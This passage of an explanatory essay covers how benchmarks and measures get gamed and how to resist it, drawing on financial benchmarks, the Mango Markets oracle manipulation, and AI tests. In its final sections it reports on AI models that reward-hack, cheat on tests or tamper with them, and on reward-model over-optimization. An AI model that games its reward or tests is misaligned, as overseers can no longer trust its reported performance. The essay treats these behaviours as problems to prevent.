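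Dividing the AI cases into two groups is more useful than separating AI from finance. One group consists of rewards that engineers use only in training, and the other consists of published scores, which have much more in common with bond ratings. The Michigan trading program fits both groups because its owner could rewrite its reward in an afternoon, but the people holding the opposite contracts would have no say in whether the owner did.

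## Ways to make a measure harder to game

People who hold contracts tied to a benchmark usually can't change how it works, so they depend on its administrator, the agent's employer or the law to protect them. In the earlier model, the amount an agent moves a measure equals the agent's stake divided by the cost of moving it, so a remedy can raise that cost or reduce the stake. Most remedies also make the measure less accurate or harder for honest people to use.

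### How much each trade should count

An administrator who calculates a benchmark from trades has to decide how much weight to give each one. Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, treat this as a problem in statistics, with the complication that the people who supply the data may profit from the answer. Each of n traders makes one trade, at a price equal to the asset's true value plus a random error. The benchmark is a weighted sum of the prices:

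benchmark = f(s₁) × X₁ + f(s₂) × X₂ + … + f(sₙ) × Xₙ

X is the price of a trade, s is its size, and f(s) is the weight the administrator gives a trade of that size. The weights must add up to one on average. The administrator chooses them to minimize the average squared error, whether the error comes from chance or manipulation.

Giving every trade the same weight in a benchmark makes manipulation very cheap, although equal weights would be right if nobody manipulated prices and small trades were as accurate as large ones. Suppose ten trades each have a weight of 0.1, and a trader's contracts gain $1,000 for each dollar the benchmark rises. If the trader pays $1 too much for a single barrel of oil, the benchmark rises by 10 cents and the contracts gain $100. Duffie and Dworczak cite a news report that oil traders did something similar, offering a small amount at a loss to push down the published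 price and then buying shiploads at the lower price.

In general, a trader with a stake of R profits from manipulation if there is a trade size for which:

R × f(s) > γ × s

The left side is the gain from distorting the price by one point, and the right side is the loss on the trade. The cost factor γ (gamma) is 1 if the bad price is the trader's only cost, and higher if the trader also risks punishment. To deter everyone with a stake of R or less, the administrator must cap a trade's weight at γ × s ÷ R, so tiny trades must have almost no weight.

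Deterring everyone is possible only if the largest stake is at most γ times the total amount that people normally trade, and contracts often cover far more than that. Even when full deterrence is possible, it may not give the most accurate benchmark. In one example with ten traders, weights that deter everyone produce an average squared error of 0.167. Weights that let a fifth of the traders manipulate reduce the error to 0.16, because the administrator can make better use of small honest trades.

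The best weight rises with the size of the trade and then levels off. If it kept rising, the traders with the largest stakes would make the largest trades and gain the most influence. But a limit on the weight gives traders a reason to split their orders. If the weight stops rising at 40 units, for example, a trader who needs 80 units can double their influence by making two trades of 40. Duffie and Dworczak show that if the administrator can't detect or prevent splitting, the weight should be proportional to size for trades of every size. The result is a volume-weighted average price (VWAP), under which splitting an order doesn't change a trader's influence.

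The table compares three formulas in another of their examples, where the average stake is twice the largest permitted trade.

| Formula | Chance that a trader manipulates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights if nobody can split orders | 28% | 0.142 |
| VWAP with a limit on each trade's weight | 24% | 0.149 |
| Ordinary VWAP | 7% | 0.19 |

The ordinary VWAP has by far the least manipulation, but its error is about a third larger than that of the best weights because it gives small honest trades too little weight and the remaining manipulated trades too much. An administrator who knows who made each trade could avoid much of this extra error by adding up each trader's orders before applying a limit.

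These results assume that traders don't collude and are as likely to want a higher benchmark as a lower one. If most traders with large stakes wanted the benchmark to move in the same direction, manipulation would push it that way as well as make it noisier. The model also leaves out formulas, such as medians, that treat extreme prices differently from others.

### Averages and medians

*Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) compares averages with medians, using a model inspired by lending programs on blockchains, which are shared records of transactions that no single company controls. These programs can make loans automatically, using a price feed, or oracle, to value the borrower's collateral.

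Changing a price in such a feed takes at least one transaction, and the network charges a fee for it whatever the size of the change. Larger changes may also cost more, as they do in ordinary markets. But Hernando-Veciana cites research suggesting that this extra cost can be negligible on a blockchain, where people can borrow large sums for the length of one transaction.

Suppose a benchmark is calculated from nine equal prices, someone wants to raise it by 1, and changing a price costs the square of the change. If the benchmark is the average, the cheapest way is to raise all nine prices by 1, which costs 9. Raising a single price by 9 would cost 81. If the benchmark is the median, raising five prices by 1 is enough, which costs only 5.

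The result reverses if the manipulator pays a flat fee for each altered price. Raising one price by 9 then moves the average for a single fee, while moving the median still takes five fees. The table adds a trimmed average, which drops the two highest and two lowest prices, and a case that combines both kinds of cost.

| Formula | Square of each change | Flat fee per altered price | Fee of 9 plus the square |
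|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9 | 1 fee | 54 |
| Average of the middle five | 7 | 3 fees | 58.9 |
| Median | 5 | 5 fees | 50 |

In the last column, the cheapest attack on the average raises three prices by 3. The trimmed average costs the most to move because the manipulator has to pay to alter two prices that don't count toward it.

Hernando-Veciana proves that, among all formulas that give the midpoint of a symmetrical set of prices, the average is the hardest to move when there are no flat fees, and the median is the hardest when there are only flat fees. The cheapest way to move the average is to raise every price by the same amount, which would move any of the other formulas just as far, so none of them can cost more to move. When flat fees and other costs both matter and the fees are high enough, a trimmed average is best, and the administrator should trim more as the fees become more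 important. The proof for trimming covers only the case where all the honest prices are equal.

LIBOR was close to the flat-fee case. A submitter could exaggerate a lot almost as easily as a little, but a trader who wanted to influence more submissions had to persuade more submitters, so trimming was a sensible choice. Heavy buying during the 4 p.m. currency fix is closer to the other case, since each further push costs more. By this reasoning, an average would protect the fix better than a median, because a dealer could move the median by distorting prices for just over half the window. But the model assumes that a manipulator pays to change each price separately, whereas buying at the start of the window can also raise the prices that follow.

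An average should give more weight to prices that are harder to manipulate. If moving a price a little further costs twice as much at a busy time as at a quiet one, the price at the busy time should count twice as much. Hernando-Veciana's results concern only the cost of manipulation, so an administrator would still have to consider how accurately each formula summarises unmanipulated prices.

### The thin market behind Mango Markets

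A good formula gives little protection if all its prices come from markets where few people trade. Mango Markets was a blockchain program that let users borrow against their holdings, including its own token, MNGO. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of MNGO, then borrowed about $110 million against his holdings, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Hernando-Veciana says Eisenberg used $10 million to move the price. Eisenberg later returned about $67 million, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*.

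The lenders bore the loss because the program treated a briefly inflated price as the real value of his collateral. Part of the alleged manipulation took place on other trading platforms. Taking the median price from several platforms would have helped only if he couldn't have moved the price on most of them.

A limit on total lending against a thinly traded token would give more protection. Suppose a trader owns tokens worth $1 million, and a program lends half the value of any token. The trader spends $2 million on more tokens, which raises the price tenfold, then borrows $5 million against the original holding and never repays it. Even if the tokens bought during the attack become worthless, the trader gains $2 million. With a $1 million limit on loans against that token, the trader would have given up $1 million of tokens for $1 million in cash, and paid for the attack as well. The limit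 also prevents honest owners of obscure tokens from borrowing as much as they might like.

Averaging the price over several hours would also make an attack harder. But a slow average is dangerous when the price falls, because the program would keep lending against value that no longer exists. An administrator can also base the measure on a deeper market, as American regulators did when they replaced LIBOR with SOFR, but the new measure may track something slightly different.

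In 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions on 23 May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025). He threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in New York, while Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. That left the government free to consider another trial.

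The judge acquitted him outright on the wire fraud charge, partly because he had made no false statement to the platform. The program itself had measured the value of his collateral. The platform had no terms of service, and in the judge's view, clicking its "borrow" button was not a promise to repay.

Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, they argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough security until they had repaid the loan. They also said that people controlled the program and could pause it, and that these people did so after the attack.

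The ruling did not make it lawful to manipulate the token's price. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that what Mango's software allowed was relevant to the charge of deceiving Mango but not to whether trading on other platforms was manipulative.

### Keeping the stake away from the measure

An organisation can make sure that people gain nothing from moving a measure, instead of making the measure harder to move. A bank could forbid its traders to contact the employees who submit interest rates, and stop basing those employees' bonuses on trading profits. This would block the favours that traders asked for in the LIBOR case, but the bank would still benefit from looking healthy. The reformers weakened that motive too by having individual submissions published only after three months.

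Changing who pays for a measure helps only if the new payer wants it to be accurate. For example, having investors instead of issuers pay for bond ratings would do little good if the investors were insurers that benefit from generous ratings.

The simplest way to remove a trading program's stake in the benchmark is to leave contracts tied to the benchmark out of the program's reward. But a firm may want the program to consider those contracts so that it can reduce the firm's overall risk. One compromise is to include the contracts but value them using a benchmark calculated without the program's own trades. In the earlier Michigan market example, the manipulator overpaid by 2,000 points and gained 4,000 on its contracts because its purchase raised the average of twenty trades. If its reward had used the average of the other nineteen, it would still have lost the 2,000 points but gained nothing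 on its contracts.

This compromise removes only the direct effect of the program's trades. The program could still learn to make purchases that lead other traders to raise their prices, and those prices would count. The firm also has little reason to adopt the change, because its real contracts would still pay according to the published benchmark. A regulator or a firm worried about fines would be more likely to want it.

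### Hidden and changing tests

Keeping test questions private stops developers from training on the answers, and replacing the questions regularly limits the damage if some leak. But outsiders can't check whether private questions are any good. Because OpenAI's engineers could read the tests in SWE-bench Verified, they were able to show that many were faulty. If the administrator of a hidden test makes similar mistakes, buyers may trust the scores for years.

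A test administrator can get some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by explaining how the test works and publishing a few examples while keeping the scored questions private. The administrator can also release old questions after replacing them, so outsiders can look for past mistakes, and let independent reviewers inspect the current ones in confidence. All of this takes money, since someone has to keep writing good questions.

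Hidden questions also don't stop developers from raising their score by submitting many models and keeping the best result, which can inflate scores on Chatbot Arena. Suppose a developer submits 20 models to a hidden test of 100 questions, and each model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. If luck affects each model's score independently, the best score will average about 59%. The administrator can correct this by testing the winner again on new questions and publishing only the second result.

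Secrecy is harder to use for a financial benchmark. Suppose an administrator calculated the currency fix from one minute chosen at random between 3:30 and 4:30 p.m., and announced the minute afterwards. A dealer who distorted the price for a single minute would have a one-in-sixty chance of choosing the right one. But an index fund trying to match the fix wouldn't know when to trade either. The five-minute window already made matching harder, and a random minute would make it much harder still. Hiding the questions in an AI test causes its honest users much less trouble, because they don't need to know the questions in advance to compare models.

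### Giving less weight to data that people can alter

A lender or other reader can discourage gaming by promising in advance to rely less on a measure, rather than discounting it after seeing how much people have gamed it. In the earlier model of unequal gaming skill, a reader who keeps adjusting to the evidence ends up giving the measure a weight of about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik show that committing to a lower weight can produce better estimates.

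With the same numbers as before, the average squared error for a reader who commits to a weight of w is:

average squared error = (1 − w)² + w⁴

The first part grows when the reader ignores useful information. The second part comes from gaming, and it shrinks quickly as the weight on the measure falls, because people game the measure less and the reader also relies on it less.

| Weight | Error from ignoring information | Error from gaming | Total |
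|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.360 | 0.026 | 0.386 |
| 0.59 | 0.168 | 0.121 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | 0.101 | 0.217 | 0.318 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The best weight is about 0.59, which reduces the error by about 9% compared with 0.68, but a promise to use it is hard to keep. Once people have responded by gaming less, the measure becomes more reliable, and the reader's best guess would use a weight of about 0.74. If people expect the reader to switch to that weight, they won't reduce their gaming. A law or a published formula that is hard to change could make the promise believable. Honest people with high scores would still get less credit than they deserve.

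In Gamba and Hennessy's model of credit risk, a lender should sometimes encourage borrowers to manipulate their data rather than deter them. This could make sense if manipulation is easier for safer borrowers. Suppose a lender rewards applicants for having a low credit card balance on the day they apply. Safe borrowers can temporarily pay off $500, but risky ones can't find the money. Although the balance becomes a less accurate measure of what people usually owe, it better predicts who can repay a loan. The policy would fail if risky borrowers could borrow the $500 from a friend.

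### Rules and penalties

In 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a global body of market regulators, published principles for financial benchmarks. One is that an administrator should anchor an important benchmark in real transactions or in quotes that others can trade on. A bank that quotes a false price may then have to trade at that price and take a loss.

Basing a benchmark on quotes that dealers must honor makes manipulation more expensive but doesn't always prevent it. Dealers manipulated ISDAFIX, a benchmark for interest rate swaps that relied on such quotes, and Duffie and Dworczak report that the fines exceeded $600 million. According to American regulators, a broker asked how much "ammo" Deutsche Bank's traders had to move the price at 11 a.m., which presumably meant how much they were willing to lose. The expected loss also depends on who can see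 the quotes. Someone will almost certainly accept a badly mispriced offer on a public screen, but in a private market it may go unaccepted.

The European Union's benchmark regulation has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. An EU amendment that took effect in January 2026 exempts most smaller benchmarks from mandatory supervision. This saves small administrators money, and errors in smaller benchmarks harm fewer people. But these benchmarks often depend on thin trading, so they may be the cheapest to manipulate.

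Regulators can also try to deter manipulation with fines. By February 2017 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission had fined dealers $5.29 billion for manipulating benchmarks. In Duffie and Dworczak's model, a greater risk of punishment raises γ and makes every distorted trade more expensive. Fines can deter manipulation only if regulators can prove it, which is difficult when a law requires them to show fraud. WilmerHale discusses the Mango ruling alongside a 2025 decision in which an American appeals court voided the conviction of the currency trader Johnson. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that in November 2026 another judge acquitted two brothers of wire fraud over a $25 million exploit of trading bots on a blockchain, though that case did not involve a price feed.

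A law can prohibit conduct without requiring proof that someone meant to deceive. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, for example, prohibits supplying false data for a benchmark if the person knew, or should have known, that it was false. A similar standard for trading programs would avoid the need to find intent in a neural network.

A rule that considered only the effect on the price could punish honest trading. It would fall hardest on a currency dealer who bought a client's whole order during the 4 p.m. window, even if that dealer made no profit. Regulators could protect dealers who record a trading plan before the window opens and then follow it. Someone would have to check the plans, because a dealer could still write one that would move the price in its favour.

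### Remedies for AI tests

Weighting by trade size has no direct equivalent in AI testing. It works because traders lose more money when they distort larger trades, whereas a developer or model that has found a loophole can usually exploit it again with almost no extra effort.

A median score across several tests is harder to game than an average. Suppose a model deserves a score of 60 on each of nine tests, but has learned the leaked answers to one and scores 100 on it. Its average rises to 64.4, while its median stays at 60. A developer would need leaked answers to five tests to raise the median. But a median can also hide a result that a regulator needs to see, such as dangerous behavior on one of the nine tests.

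Closing loopholes directly has the most encouraging experimental evidence. It sharply reduced cheating in Thaman's 2026 *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, but the changes addressed only shortcuts the researcher already knew about. Efroni's planted loopholes have the same limitation.

Hidden tests protect against leaked answers, but adding them to an AI judge helped little in Gabor and colleagues' 2025 experiments on cheating. An evaluator who can use only one of these checks should consider whether the main risk is that the model has seen the answers or that it will tamper with the test.

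Relying less on a flawed measure also works in training. Gao and colleagues' experiments showed the danger of optimizing a reward model's score too far. Stopping training early gives the reward model less influence, much as a lender can commit to giving a credit score less weight. A developer can keep such a commitment more easily because it controls the training and can check the model against human judgements at several stopping points. A buyer who sees only the finished model's published score doesn't have that control.
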